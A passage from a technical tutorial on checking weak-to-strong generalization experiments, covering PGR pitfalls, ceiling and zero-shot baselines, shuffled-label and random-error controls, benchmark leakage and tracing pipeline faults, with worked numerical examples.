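A reversed gap can mean that the ceiling model trained badly, but here the supposedly weak model, Mistral-7B, seems to be the better one. As a ceiling model, it scored 90.2% on Hellaswag and 89.8% on story judging, ahead of Llama3-8B on both. The two models are similar in size, and a newer or slightly larger model isn't necessarily stronger on every task. Running the ceiling check before the weak-to-strong runs would reveal the reversed gap early enough to choose another pair.

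### When every model is almost perfect

The gap also disappears when a task is too easy, as in the four datasets that EleutherAI dropped. The near-perfect scores on these datasets are worth investigating, because even the teacher, with only 0.5 billion parameters, reached them. The tasks may be easy, or the data may contain a shortcut, such as wrong answers that are always shorter than the right ones. Both explanations are inferences from the scores alone.

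The code from Burns and colleagues contains a smaller shortcut of this kind. Some questions in the reading-comprehension set CosmosQA offer "None of the above choices" as an answer. When that answer is correct, the code always shows one of the others and labels it incorrect. The phrase can appear only when a different answer is correct, so every item that shows it is labeled "incorrect", and a model can learn this rule without reading the passage. Only some items contain the phrase, so the task stays difficult, but the shortcut can raise the scores of all three models.

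A researcher can look for shortcuts by training the small model on the candidate answers without the questions. If the model still scores well, it doesn't need to solve the task to get a high score, and a student that beats it may only be better at using the shortcut.

### When the student beats the ceiling

When a student beats the ceiling, the amount by which PGR exceeds 1 depends on the student's lead and on the size of the gap:

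PGR − 1 = (student − ceiling) / (ceiling − teacher)

Shi and colleagues report several PGRs above 1. In their method, the teacher answers each maths question ten times, and the student trains only on questions where enough of the answers agree. The trained student then answers the discarded questions and again keeps only consistent answers, and a fresh copy of the student trains on both sets. The table shows their best results on GSM8K and on MATH, which is harder.

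| Student and test set | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Lead over ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.8 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 1.21 | 15 of 1,319 questions |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 23.8 | 35.2 | 33.2 | 1.21 | 10 of 500 questions |
| Deepseek 67B, MATH | 11.4 | 21.8 | 19.6 | 1.27 | 11 of 500 questions |

Each lead is about as large as the standard error of a single score. The students were also chosen by test score from several versions with different agreement thresholds, which favours lucky versions. These numbers are good evidence that the students came close to the ceiling, but weak evidence that they passed it.

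The paper includes a useful test of this. The MATH results above use 500 questions, but the team also scored 13 versions of the Deepseek student on all 5,000. Seven of the 13 had a PGR above 1 on the 500 questions, but only three did on the full set. One version fell from 1.20 to 0.99, and the best one fell from 1.27 to 1.07.

Shi and colleagues attribute the lower PGRs to the teacher, whose score fell from 11.4% to 9.3% on the larger set. That can't explain a drop below 1, because if the other scores stay fixed, a lower teacher score moves PGR closer to 1 but never past it. The version with a PGR of 0.99 fell below 1 because its own score dropped from 21.2% to 20.0% while the ceiling rose from 19.6% to 20.1%.

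A student can still have a real advantage over its ceiling model. In this experiment, the student learned from solutions written by its teacher, another language model, while the ceiling model learned from the dataset's own solutions. The teacher's solutions may be longer or easier to imitate. To separate the effect of these differences from that of label correctness, a researcher could train another ceiling model on the teacher's solutions that reach the right answer. Soft labels can have a similar effect in yes-or-no tasks, because a label of 55% includes information about an item's difficulty that a true label of 100% lacks.

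Anyone who reports a PGR above 1 should also print the scores behind it, so that readers can recalculate it and catch errors. Shi and colleagues' table for runs without worked solutions gives the same teacher score (14.6) and ceiling score (30.93) for MATH as for GSM8K. With those scores, the MATH student's PGR would be −0.20, but the table lists −0.32, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

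### When the student gets extra training

Some methods add a training step that would help a model whatever labels it is trained on. If the ceiling model doesn't get the same step, the method's PGR includes gains from better training in general.

In their reward modelling experiments, Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without using the human preferences, before it saw any weak labels. This extra training improved the student, but it also improved models trained on true labels, so they gave it to the ceiling model too. The 10 to 20 points of PGR that they credit to the extra training therefore already account for the higher ceiling.

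In an invented example, a teacher scores 60, a student 62 and the ceiling model 80, so PGR is 0.10. An extra training step then raises the student to 66 and the ceiling to 84. PGR would be 6/20, or 0.30, with the old ceiling, but it is 6/24, or 0.25, with the matched one. The outdated ceiling therefore accounts for a quarter of the apparent increase in PGR.

Longer training, additional unlabelled text and better prompts all raise the same issue. The confidence loss is a less clear case, because it is meant to let the student disagree with wrong labels, and there are none among the true labels. The older script from Burns and colleagues always trains the ceiling model with plain cross-entropy, even when the student uses the confidence loss. Training one ceiling model with each loss makes sense when compute allows. If the confidence loss raises the score on true labels too, some of its benefit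 is unrelated to weak supervision.

### Whether true labels set an upper limit

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that a student may be able to exceed the ceiling, because a weak teacher can know things that the student doesn't. A student that combined its own knowledge with its teacher's could beat one that only learned to use its own.

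To study this, they measured how similar the two models' mistakes are. For yes-or-no tasks, the simplest version of the measure is

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. The share expected by chance, c_exp, follows from their accuracies a₁ and a₂:

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as two unrelated models with those accuracies, and 1 means they are always right and wrong together. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the models' probabilities.

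Suppose a teacher is right on 60% of items and a ceiling model on 80%, so c_exp is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. If their mistakes are unrelated, k is 0 and both are wrong on only 8% of items, so a student that always chose the correct answer when they disagreed could reach 92%. If instead the ceiling model is right wherever the teacher is, they agree on 80% of items and k is about 0.55. The same student could then reach only 80%, because the teacher is never right where the ceiling model is wrong.

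Goel and colleagues trained students from 12 model pairs on each of 15 datasets, for 180 runs. Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their teachers (p < 0.01). The team concludes that weak-to-strong training could reach higher performance than earlier estimates suggested if students made good use of their teachers' knowledge.

The correlation fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A student may also gain more on some tasks because its teacher's mistakes there are harder to imitate, even if it learns no new facts from the teacher. For yes-or-no tasks, the 92% limit in the example is far too high. A teacher that guessed at random would also be right on half of the ceiling model's mistakes, which would give a limit of 90%. Most of the teacher's apparent contribution could be lucky guesses, which the student can't distinguish from real knowledge.

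Even if the argument is right, PGR remains useful as a comparison with a stated reference. A value of 1 means that the student did as well as the same model trained on true labels with a particular method and amount of data. That reference doesn't have to be the model's best possible result, so further improvement may be possible, and a value above 1 isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, a model may do well on a task when prompted without any training, but that score measures something different from the ceiling.

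### Dropping pairs without a positive gap

The plotting notebook from Burns and colleagues excludes pairs without a positive gap, then reports the median PGR for each loss. This exclusion prevents absurd values like the 9.3 on Hellaswag, but when the gap is small, chance determines which pairs remain.

Suppose the teacher, the student and the ceiling model are equally good, and their scores differ only through independent noise of the same size. All six possible orders are then equally likely:

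| Order from lowest to highest score | Notebook | Student beats teacher? | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher, student, ceiling | keeps | yes | between 0 and 1 |
| teacher, ceiling, student | keeps | yes | above 1 |
| student, teacher, ceiling | keeps | no | below 0 |
| student, ceiling, teacher | drops | no | – |
| ceiling, student, teacher | drops | no | – |
| ceiling, teacher, student | drops | yes | – |

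The student beats its teacher in three of the six orders, as it should, but in two of the three orders that the notebook keeps. The rule favours cases where the teacher scored low by chance, which makes the student look good.

The median PGR of the kept cases lies between 0 and 1. If high and low errors are equally likely, as with normally distributed noise, the median is exactly 0.5. A reader would conclude that the student recovered half of the gap, although there was no gap. The ratio would have the same median without the exclusion rule, so PGR is unreliable when noise determines the denominator.

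In real experiments, the three models' scores aren't independent. They come from the same test set, and a student trained by a teacher that scores low by chance is likely to score somewhat low too, which makes the bias smaller. The bias also shrinks as the true gap between teacher and ceiling grows, so it shouldn't matter much when the ceiling is 20 points above the teacher.

The current notebook averages over seeds before it compares the teacher with the ceiling, so it keeps or drops all of a pair's seeds together. The older notebook compares them separately in each run, so it can keep one seed of a pair and drop another, and the seeds it drops are those where the teacher did unusually well. Averaging first is safer, but only if there are several seeds.

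A researcher can reduce the bias by setting a minimum gap in advance and using separate runs to decide which pairs meet it. The results should still include the excluded pairs, with the difference between student and teacher in place of PGR. In Guo and Yang's experiments with Mistral-7B teaching Llama3-8B, the plain student's largest loss was the 22.5 points on story judging. That task has no valid PGR, so a summary based only on PGR would omit this loss.

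## Controls that remove or replace the teacher's information

A pipeline can pass the identity and ceiling checks and still produce a misleading result, because neither check shows that the student needed this teacher's labels. A capable model might have scored just as well with worse labels or with none.

A researcher can remove or replace the teacher's information by prompting the student without training it, shuffling the weak labels, replacing the teacher's errors with random ones, or measuring how well a very simple predictor does on the same data.

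### Prompting the student without training it

The *zero-shot baseline* is the score the student model gets from a prompt alone. For SciQ, Burns and colleagues used a prompt that described the format (a science question, then an answer) and told the model to respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The baseline needs no training, so it takes little compute compared with the rest of the experiment.

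If the teacher's labels helped, the trained student should beat a model of the same size prompted zero-shot. On chess puzzles, some students with much weaker teachers scored below this baseline after training on their teacher's chosen moves for 50,000 puzzles, so training on the weak labels had made them worse at the task. Zero-shot prompting was a strong baseline because the GPT-4-family models had seen chess games during pretraining, written as lists of moves in the same notation as the puzzles.

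PGR doesn't show whether training made the student worse, because the formula leaves out the student's zero-shot score. Suppose the teacher solves 20% of the puzzles, the trained student 30% and the ceiling model 60%. PGR is 0.25, which looks like a modest success. But if the student solved 35% before training, then training on the teacher's labels lowered its score by five points.

An average can also hide where training helps. When Burns and colleagues trained models on the correct moves for easy puzzles only, the models generally beat the zero-shot baseline on the whole test set, but on hard puzzles they matched it or did slightly worse.

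A *few-shot baseline* adds some solved examples to the prompt. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared zero-shot prompts, prompts with five correctly labelled examples, and fine-tuning on true labels. Both kinds of prompt worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models, five examples were competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks, so a few examples were enough to draw out abilities these models already had.

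Putting five correct labels in the prompt gives the student information that a weak-to-strong student doesn't get. A fairer comparison uses the teacher's labels in the prompt instead. This lowered accuracy, as expected, but the largest prompted students did about as well as, or better than, students given plain fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than prompting with weak labels.

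A low zero-shot score is harder to interpret, because a model may know the answer and still respond badly to the prompt. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested Llama 3 base models on spotting false claims, checking maths solutions and choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Even with a highly optimised prompt, zero-shot accuracy was often no better than guessing.

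The same models did much better with a method that also used no outside labels. It searches for a set of labels that the model can each predict from all the others, without contradictions such as two different answers to one question both being marked as true. Training the model on these labels matched training on ground-truth labels on the false-claims and maths tasks. A student may therefore beat a 50% zero-shot baseline with little help from its teacher, and an unsupervised method like this one is a stricter baseline when compute allows.

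The same study includes a task that the model can't solve without labels. Each item is a pair of poems, and the "better" poem is always the one that mentions the sun, but nothing tells the model this. The unsupervised method did no better than chance. A researcher could use a task like this to test a weak-to-strong pipeline. The zero-shot baseline should be about 50%, and a student with reasonably accurate weak labels should score well above it. If the baseline is high, the answers are probably leaking into the prompt.

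Not every newer experiment reports a zero-shot baseline. Lang and colleagues list only variants of fine-tuning, the teacher's score and the ceiling. In their 2026 study of AI research agents, Wen and colleagues ran a zero-shot baseline with an optimised prompt alongside four tuned methods. That baseline also helps to explain a later result, in which a method the agents had discovered transferred to maths but failed on coding. The method relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on coding.

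### Shuffling the weak labels

In the *shuffled-label control*, the researcher randomly reassigns the weak labels among the training examples and trains the student as usual. This keeps the proportion of each label the same but removes any relationship between the labels and the examples.

A student trained on shuffled labels should score about 50% on a task with two equally common classes. Its training loss is lowest when it predicts the average label for every item, and a constant prediction is right on half of a balanced test set. If 60% of the items belong to one class, a constant prediction can score 60%. These expectations, and the others for shuffled labels below, follow from the loss formula, not from published runs.

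A score far above the expected one can mean that true labels are reaching the student some other way, or that the shuffle did nothing. The code from Burns and colleagues trains only on "soft_label", so shuffling "hard_label" has no effect. Shuffling whole rows only changes their order, because each text keeps its label. The researcher can catch such mistakes by comparing each text's class before and after the shuffle. If the two classes are equally common, about half should match.

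The validation labels also need to be shuffled. Otherwise, early stopping will select the checkpoint where the student agrees most with the teacher's real labels, which reintroduces some of the teacher's information.

If the shuffled run suggests a leak, researchers can remove the true labels from the student's files. When their results looked too good to be true, Wen, Ankner and colleagues copied the dataset into a new file without labels and ran the method again. One of them also replicated the findings with a different codebase and model.

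#### Why a short run can stay above 50%

A shuffled run can also score above 50% when nothing is wrong. In the paper, Burns and colleagues initialized the student's classification layer with the weights the pretrained model uses to score "0" and "1" as the next token, so the student makes a kind of zero-shot prediction before its first training step. The accuracy of this prediction depends on whether the text leads the model to connect 1 with "correct". The released code starts the layer at zero instead.

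Shuffled labels erase this head start slowly. After shuffling, the label averages 0.5 for every item, so training pulls all predictions towards 50%. A prediction of 80% might fall to 60%, and one of 30% might rise to 45%. Each is still on its original side of 50%, so accuracy hasn't changed. Accuracy drops only once the random variation in the labels outweighs what is left of the original difference.

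The researcher should record accuracy before the first training step and track the predicted probabilities as well as the final score. If accuracy starts at 65% and is still 60% after a short run, while the probabilities are moving towards 50%, the cause is probably incomplete training rather than a leak.

Starting the layer at zero avoids this problem, but the score can still vary by chance. In 1,000 balanced examples, shuffled labels will typically match the true ones about 484 to 516 times, rather than exactly 500. A model that already represents correctness clearly may pick up this small chance correlation and score well above 50%, or well below it if the correlation is negative. Averaging the scores from several shuffles is therefore better than relying on one.

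The confidence loss changes the expected result more fundamentally. For the largest students, Burns and colleagues gave the student's own rounded prediction a weight of up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for the weak label. A shuffled label averages 0.5, so when the student's prediction rounds up to 1, its average target is

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875

When the student's prediction rounds down to 0, the target is 0.125. Training then makes the student more confident in its existing predictions, even though the labels are useless. If the student scores as well with shuffled labels as with real ones, the method's gain comes from the student's own predictions and not from its teacher.

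### Replacing the teacher's errors with random ones

Another control keeps the labels as accurate as the teacher's but removes the pattern in the errors. If the teacher mislabels 40% of the student's training examples, the researcher starts with the true labels and flips a random 40% of them. Flipped labels are hard labels, so the run with the real teacher should use hard labels too.

With enough data, the student should come close to its ceiling. Let e be the share of flipped labels. Among items whose true label is 1, a share of 1 − e still has the label 1. Among items whose true label is 0, a share of e now has the label 1. A student that can't tell which labels were flipped minimises its loss by predicting these shares:

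- 1 − e when the true label is 1
- e when the true label is 0

If e is below 0.5, rounding these predictions gives the right answer every time. So in principle, labels that are 60% accurate can train a student that is 100% accurate.

With less data, the student works more like a majority vote over the labels of training examples it treats as alike. If each label has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 25 labels is right about 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

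A majority vote among similar examples doesn't correct systematic errors. If the teacher marks every answer that contains a technical term as correct, similar examples share the same wrong label, and more data only trains the student to reproduce the mistake more accurately. To do better than the teacher, the student has to rely on what it learned in pretraining rather than on the consistent pattern in the labels. Weak-to-strong experiments are meant to measure this effect, and random errors don't test it.

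The random-error run is still a useful reference. If the student scores 78% with random errors and 68% with the teacher's labels, the pattern in the teacher's errors probably accounts for most of the ten-point difference. If it does badly in both runs, it may have too little data or training to learn well despite that many errors.

#### Simulated teachers

Burns and colleagues tested the difference between random and systematic errors. They used a mid-sized model to convert each SciQ item into a list of numerical features, then trained linear probes on the first k features. A probe with more features can reproduce any probe with fewer, because it can ignore the extra ones. The narrower probes, acting as teachers, trained on 10,000 examples and then labelled another 13,000 for the wider probes.

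| Errors in the weak labels | Result |
|---|---|
| The narrower probe's own errors | The student barely improves on its teacher |
| Random flips at the same error rates | The student scores well above the accuracy of its labels |
| The errors of a 300-feature probe, plus random flips | The student scores close to the 300-feature probe |

In the last experiment, the student got rid of the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the voting argument predicts.

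The team also compared six equally accurate sets of labels on each of several language datasets. One set came from a real weak model. The team made each of the others by flipping true labels on a different group of items: random items, the longest texts, the shortest texts, the items where the ceiling model was least confident, or those where it was most confidently correct. PGR varied widely between the sets. Students learned the errors on the longest texts much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. When the flips were random, the students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

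In an extreme version, Burns and colleagues made the teacher's errors trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every item that gave the teacher's verdict and asked for the student's. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with the plain loss, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 (uncertainty ±0.108) with the confidence loss, which still helped on several tasks. Other researchers can use this as a test with a known answer, since PGR should be close to zero when the student trains with the plain loss and can read the teacher's verdict.

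Real teachers fall between these extremes. In the main experiments, students copied some of their teachers' errors, but larger students copied fewer than smaller ones. Shi and colleagues later reported that strong students overfit to wrong labels in maths too. They also warned that filtering out wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, so a filtered run can differ in its questions as well as its number of errors.

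### Testing a predictor that sees only surface features

A *shortcut baseline* is a simple model, such as logistic regression, that uses only features that shouldn't be enough to solve the task. Examples are text length and, when a dataset combines several sources, the source of each item. The researcher trains the baseline twice on the student's half of the data, once with true labels and once with weak labels, and scores both versions on the test set.

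On balanced data with no shortcut, the version with true labels and the version with weak labels should both score about 50%. If the version with true labels scores well above that, the dataset contains a shortcut. The version with weak labels shows whether the student could have learned the shortcut from its teacher.

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student 67% and the ceiling model 80%, for a PGR of 0.35. If a predictor that uses only the length of each answer scores 68% after training on the same weak labels, a model could achieve the student's gain without understanding the questions. To test whether the student actually uses length, the researcher can build a test set in which correct and incorrect answers have the same distribution of lengths, then score the teacher, student and ceiling model again. If the student's lead over the teacher disappears, length probably explains it.

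The experiment with errors on the longest texts suggests that students learn this kind of feature easily. But a surface feature can also be a legitimate part of a task. Detailed chatbot answers, for example, may be both longer and more helpful, so a score above 50% is a reason to look closer but not necessarily a fault.

The shortcut baseline should have access to the same information as the method under test. A method that pools many solutions to the same maths problem can use how often each answer appears, but a student that judges one solution at a time can't. Wen and colleagues (2026) balanced the correct and incorrect coding solutions at every difficulty level, yet AI agents still found shortcuts in the maths and coding tests, including answer frequency. A low baseline score rules out only the features that researchers thought to include.

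### When the student already knows the answers

The labels are supposed to bring out what the student learned in pretraining, so that knowledge isn't a flaw in the experiment. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of copies of open models from different stages of pretraining. The copies began to beat their teachers only as pretraining progressed. In the paper's mathematical model of a difficult task, a student that starts from random weights fails to learn even from true labels, so its ceiling is below the teacher's score.

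Test items that the student has already memorised distort the measurement in any experiment. Burns and colleagues use the term *pretraining leakage* more broadly, for pretraining data that already contains human-level answers to the kind of question in the experiment. This broader leakage is a concern if the student stands in for a future system whose knowledge goes beyond anything humans have written. Burns and colleagues considered it highly likely that their models had seen simple science questions like those in SciQ, and warned that this could make the results too optimistic. The image experiment with DINO avoids the problem because those students saw no class labels in pretraining.

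Memorised test answers raise the student, ceiling and zero-shot baseline scores together, because the same model produces all three. The example below assumes the student model has memorised 30% of the test items and answers them correctly in every run, while the teacher has seen none of them.

| | Teacher | Zero-shot | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items only | 60 | 55 | 66 | 80 | 0.30 |
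| Whole test set | 60 | 68.5 | 76.2 | 86 | 0.62 |

PGR doubles, although the student is no better on new questions. The student matches the ceiling model on the memorised items, so those items count as fully recovered. If the teacher had memorised the same items, the teacher's score would rise to 72 and PGR would go back to 0.30. The bias is therefore largest when only the student has memorised test items, which could easily happen when an old, small teacher is paired with a much newer student.

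None of the earlier checks would reliably detect memorised leaked answers. The ceiling looks healthy, and an identity check with the student model would put the same memorised answers in both the teacher and student roles. The high zero-shot score is a warning, but general knowledge could produce it too. Yao and colleagues' comparison of pretraining stages has the same limitation, because a model learns both general knowledge and leaked answers as it trains on more text.

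#### Measuring leaked test items

A more direct test is to see whether a model can write out test items that are not in its prompt. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* with four public base models and 20 test sets. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote the next questions in the test set, in order and with the correct answers. One reproduced a typo from a coding problem.

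The team counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalisation and spacing but didn't count paraphrases. They also excluded items in the prompt.

The results varied widely between models. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the coding test HumanEval, 85.4% of the science test OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K. MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, but only 4.4% of GSM8K and no complete OpenBookQA items. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base reproduced 9.1% and 6.7% of HumanEval, respectively, and no complete OpenBookQA items.

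Several of these test sets appear in weak-to-strong experiments. Burns and colleagues used OpenBookQA, HellaSwag and PIQA, and both Shi and colleagues and Guo and Yang used GSM8K. The 2026 results show that a new student model needs checking, but they don't show that the models in those older experiments had seen the tests. No model reproduced a complete HellaSwag or PIQA item, though Qin and colleagues point out that finding no leaks doesn't prove that the training data was clean.

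To estimate how much a score depends on leaked items, the team counted every leaked item as wrong and kept the test set the same size. ERNIE's average over the 20 test sets fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. Its OpenBookQA score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%.

That last drop says little about what ERNIE can do without leaks, because the adjustment also removes credit for items that it could have solved anyway. The published percentages make it possible to calculate ERNIE's accuracy on leaked and other items separately:

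| Test set | Leaked items | Accuracy on leaked items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 427 of 500 | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | about 1,057 of 1,319 | 92% | 87% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 155 of 448 | 76% | 50% |

On OpenBookQA, ERNIE got 71 of the other 73 items right. It may have learned the material, or it may have memorised those items without reproducing them in the test. Leakage seems to matter much more on GPQA-Main. ERNIE's accuracy on the remaining items there is close to the 48% to 51% that the other three models scored on the full test, although the leaked items may also be easier.

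In a weak-to-strong experiment, removing leaked items is better than marking them wrong. If only the student model has memorised them, marking them wrong could lower both the student's score and the ceiling below the teacher's score. The researcher can run the continuation test on both models, drop every item that either one reproduces, and recalculate all the scores on the rest. In the invented example, this brings PGR from 0.62 back to 0.30. When most of the test set has leaked, as with ERNIE and OpenBookQA, too few items remain for a precise estimate, so the experiment needs a new test set.

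A match isn't always evidence of a leak. WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns and names, consists of sentence pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model given one sentence can often write the other without having memorised it. All four models reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of this test, including the two with few matches elsewhere. Qin and colleagues don't treat these matches as leakage.

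## Tracing a failed check to its cause

Faults are easier to see in a control than in the main run, where nobody knows what the student should score. For example, on a balanced yes-or-no task, the teacher might score 70%, the student 78% and the ceiling model 90%, for a PGR of 0.40. In an identity run, the student should score about 70%, so a score of 50% or 30% would need an explanation.

The weak labels should also be about 70% accurate, because the teacher has trained on neither the second half of the data nor the test set and should do equally well on both.

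The table shows how common faults would change each check in this example. The "ceiling through the label file" comes from a run where true answers replace the weak labels in the saved file. PGR uses an ordinary ceiling run, which trains on the same half but takes its labels directly from the dataset. The values come from the arithmetic below, not from published runs.

| Fault | Accuracy of stored labels | Identity run: student minus teacher | Ceiling through the label file | PGR in the main run |
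|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 | 90 | 0.40 |
| Labels joined to the wrong examples before saving | 50 | −20 | 90 | −1.0 |
| Labels joined to the wrong examples after loading | 70 | −20 | 50 | −1.0 |
| Classes swapped before saving | 30 | −40 | 90 | −2.4 |
| Classes swapped after loading | 70 | −40 | 10 | −2.4 |
| True labels in 20% of the file | 76 | 0 or slightly above | 90 | rises |
| Teacher labels its own training data | 95 | about 0 | 90 | close to 1 |
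| Related items in both halves | 76 | about 0 | 90 | rises |
| 10% of test items in the teacher's half | 70 | −3 | 90 | 0.29 |
| 10% of test items in the student's half | 70 | 0 | 91 | 0.34 |
| Learning rate too low for the student | 70 | below 0 | below 90 | rises or falls |
| Worse prompt for the student | 70 | below 0 | below 90 | rises or falls |
| Student reads the teacher's token numbers | 70 | 0 | about 50 | about −1.0 |

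### Wrong or reversed labels

If every label ends up on a random other example, label accuracy and the student's score both fall to about 50%, as in the shuffled-label control.

The ceiling run helps to locate the fault. If the labels became misaligned with their examples after the pipeline loaded the file, true labels that follow the same code path will be misaligned too, and the ceiling will also be about 50%. A ceiling model that gets its labels straight from the dataset will still score 90%. If the ordinary ceiling run uses the broken code path, PGR is (50 − 70)/(50 − 70) = 1, a perfect score, even though both models are guessing.

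Burns and colleagues' code for language tasks keeps each text and its label in one row, so labels are unlikely to be paired with the wrong texts. Their image-recognition script loads the images twice, once for AlexNet's labels and once for the student's features, and stops if the true labels from the two passes don't match. Any pipeline that keeps texts and labels in separate lists needs a similar test.

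Suppose such a pipeline drops one overlong text but keeps its label, so that every later label moves to the wrong text. If this happens 30% of the way through the file, label accuracy is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56%. The identity run may score higher, because the misplaced labels act as random noise and a student with enough data can partly average them out. It is therefore better to look for a partial fault in the label file.

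If the true answers in the file moved along with the predictions, the two still agree 70% of the time, even though both are paired with the wrong texts. The researcher should therefore look up each text's true answer in the original dataset instead of relying on the answers stored in the file.

Swapping the two classes makes every right label wrong and every wrong label right, so label accuracy falls from 70% to 30%. The identity student learns the reverse of its teacher's answers and also scores about 30%. On a balanced test, a score this far below 50% is a strong sign of a swap, because a student that has learned nothing scores about 50%.

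A partial swap can look like misplaced labels. If a researcher combines two equally large sources whose labels are 70% accurate, but one source uses 1 for "incorrect", the measured label accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%. Measuring each source separately gives 70% and 30%, which reveals the swap.

### Labels that are too accurate

If true labels replace a random 20% of the weak ones, label accuracy rises to 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 76%. The identity student may then beat its teacher, because some of its true labels are for examples the teacher was not trained on. But the improvement could be too small to notice, because the teacher reached only 70% when trained entirely on true labels, which leaves the same model little room to improve unless the teacher had too little data. Even if true labels replaced all the weak ones, the identity student would score about 70%, because it would be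 trained the same way as the teacher.

The leak can raise PGR even when the identity run looks normal, because the stronger student has more room to improve. Suppose the student recognises a certain kind of question, and the teacher labels 40% of those questions correctly. Without the leak, most of those labels are wrong. With it, 0.8 × 40 + 20 = 52% are right, so a student that follows the majority gets these questions right.

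This mistake is easy to make in the older script from Burns and colleagues. The fields "soft_label" and "hard_label" both hold the true answer in the original data and the teacher's prediction in the teacher's output. If someone passes the original data to the student by mistake, the code trains it on true labels without an error message. The true answers are stored as exactly 0 or 1, and a teacher's probabilities almost never are, so counting the exact zeros and ones in the file is a quick test for this leak. The test doesn't work with hard labels, which are 0 or 1 in both datasets.

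A similar problem arises when the teacher labels the examples it trained on. It may have memorised many of the answers, so perhaps 95% of its labels are right. The main student then trains on almost perfect labels and scores close to its 90% ceiling. The identity student trains on nearly the same labels as its teacher did and scores about 70%, so the identity run passes despite the problem. The released code stores the teacher's accuracy on the labelled half and on the test set in one results file, where the gap between 95% and 70% would be easy to see.

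A related item raises label accuracy less than a leaked one. Suppose 40% of the items in the second half share a question with an item in the first half, and the teacher labels these with 85% accuracy. Overall label accuracy is then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 85% = 76%, the same as with the 20% leak. Measuring accuracy separately for items with and without a relative in the first half distinguishes the two causes. If related items are the cause, accuracy would be 85% for items with a relative and 70% for the rest, while a random leak would give about 76% for both groups. The identity run should stay near 70%, because the more accurate labels only repeat what the teacher already learned.

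Small leaks are hard to detect. With 10,000 weak labels and 1,000 test items, the difference between the teacher's two accuracies has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The six-point rise from a 20% leak is four times that error, but a 5% leak adds only 1.5 points, which could be mistaken for sampling noise.

### Test items in the training data

Copies of test items in the training data can lower PGR in a weak-to-strong experiment, because the student memorises its teacher's answers to those items instead of the true ones. In other experiments, such copies usually inflate test scores.

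Suppose 10% of the test items also appear in the student's half, and every model memorises the labels it trains on. The ceiling model gets all of these items right, so its score rises from 90% to 91% (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 100). The student repeats the teacher's labels on these items, which are right 70% of the time, so its score falls from 78% to 77.2% (0.9 × 78 + 0.1 × 70). PGR drops from 0.40 to 0.34 (7.2/21). The identity run doesn't change, because that student would have scored 70% on these items anyway.

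If the copies are in the teacher's half instead, the teacher's test score rises to 0.9 × 70 + 10 = 73%, but its labels on the second half are still 70% accurate. The identity student scores 70%, three points below its teacher, and PGR in the main run is (78 − 73)/(90 − 73), or 0.29. Real models memorise less completely, so these effects are upper limits. Searching the training data for each test item is more reliable than relying on a three-point difference in scores.

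### Faults in how the student trains

When the learning rate is too low, the student finishes training before it has learned the task. The labels are still 70% accurate, but the identity student might reach only 62% and the ceiling model only 80%. PGR can then fall below or rise above the correct 0.40. If the main student drops to 72%, PGR is 2/10, or 0.20. If it drops only to 77%, PGR is 7/10, or 0.70, which looks like an improvement.

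The identity run detects a learning rate that is too low only when teacher and student have separate rates. The code from Burns and colleagues gives a model the same default rate in both roles, so a low rate lowers both scores and they still match. The default rates are "not particularly tuned", according to a comment in the code, and they drop fivefold between GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large. Repeating the ceiling run at three times the default rate, and again at a third of it, would show whether the default suits the student.

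A worse prompt produces the same pattern. For example, if the training items leave out the question, the student has to judge each answer without knowing what was asked, and both the identity run and the ceiling score lower. Printing one training item and one test item exactly as the student receives them is usually enough to tell this fault from a bad learning rate.

Before a language model reads a text, a *tokeniser* splits it into tokens and replaces each one with a number. These numbers differ between model families. The saved label file contains both the text and the teacher's token numbers, but the released code ignores the numbers and tokenises the text again for the student. A pipeline that reused the teacher's numbers would give a student from another family gibberish. The identity run would still pass, because its teacher and student share a tokeniser, but a ceiling run through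 the label file would score about 50%.

Tokenisers can also change which test items are scored. The released code drops items that are too long for the model it is scoring, and a text can be too long for one tokeniser but not for another. Two models may therefore be scored on slightly different sets of items. Comparing the number of scored items will usually reveal the difference.

One tokenisation fault in this code affects every GPT-2 model equally. The code finds the end of a text by counting the tokens whose ID isn't 0, assuming that 0 is used only for padding. But in GPT-2's vocabulary, 0 is the exclamation mark. For "I loved it!", the code therefore takes the model's prediction one token too early, and a review with five exclamation marks loses its last five tokens. An identity check can't reveal this fault because it affects the teacher and student in the same way.

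### The order of diagnosis

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least compute, since the later ones are easier to interpret once the earlier ones pass:

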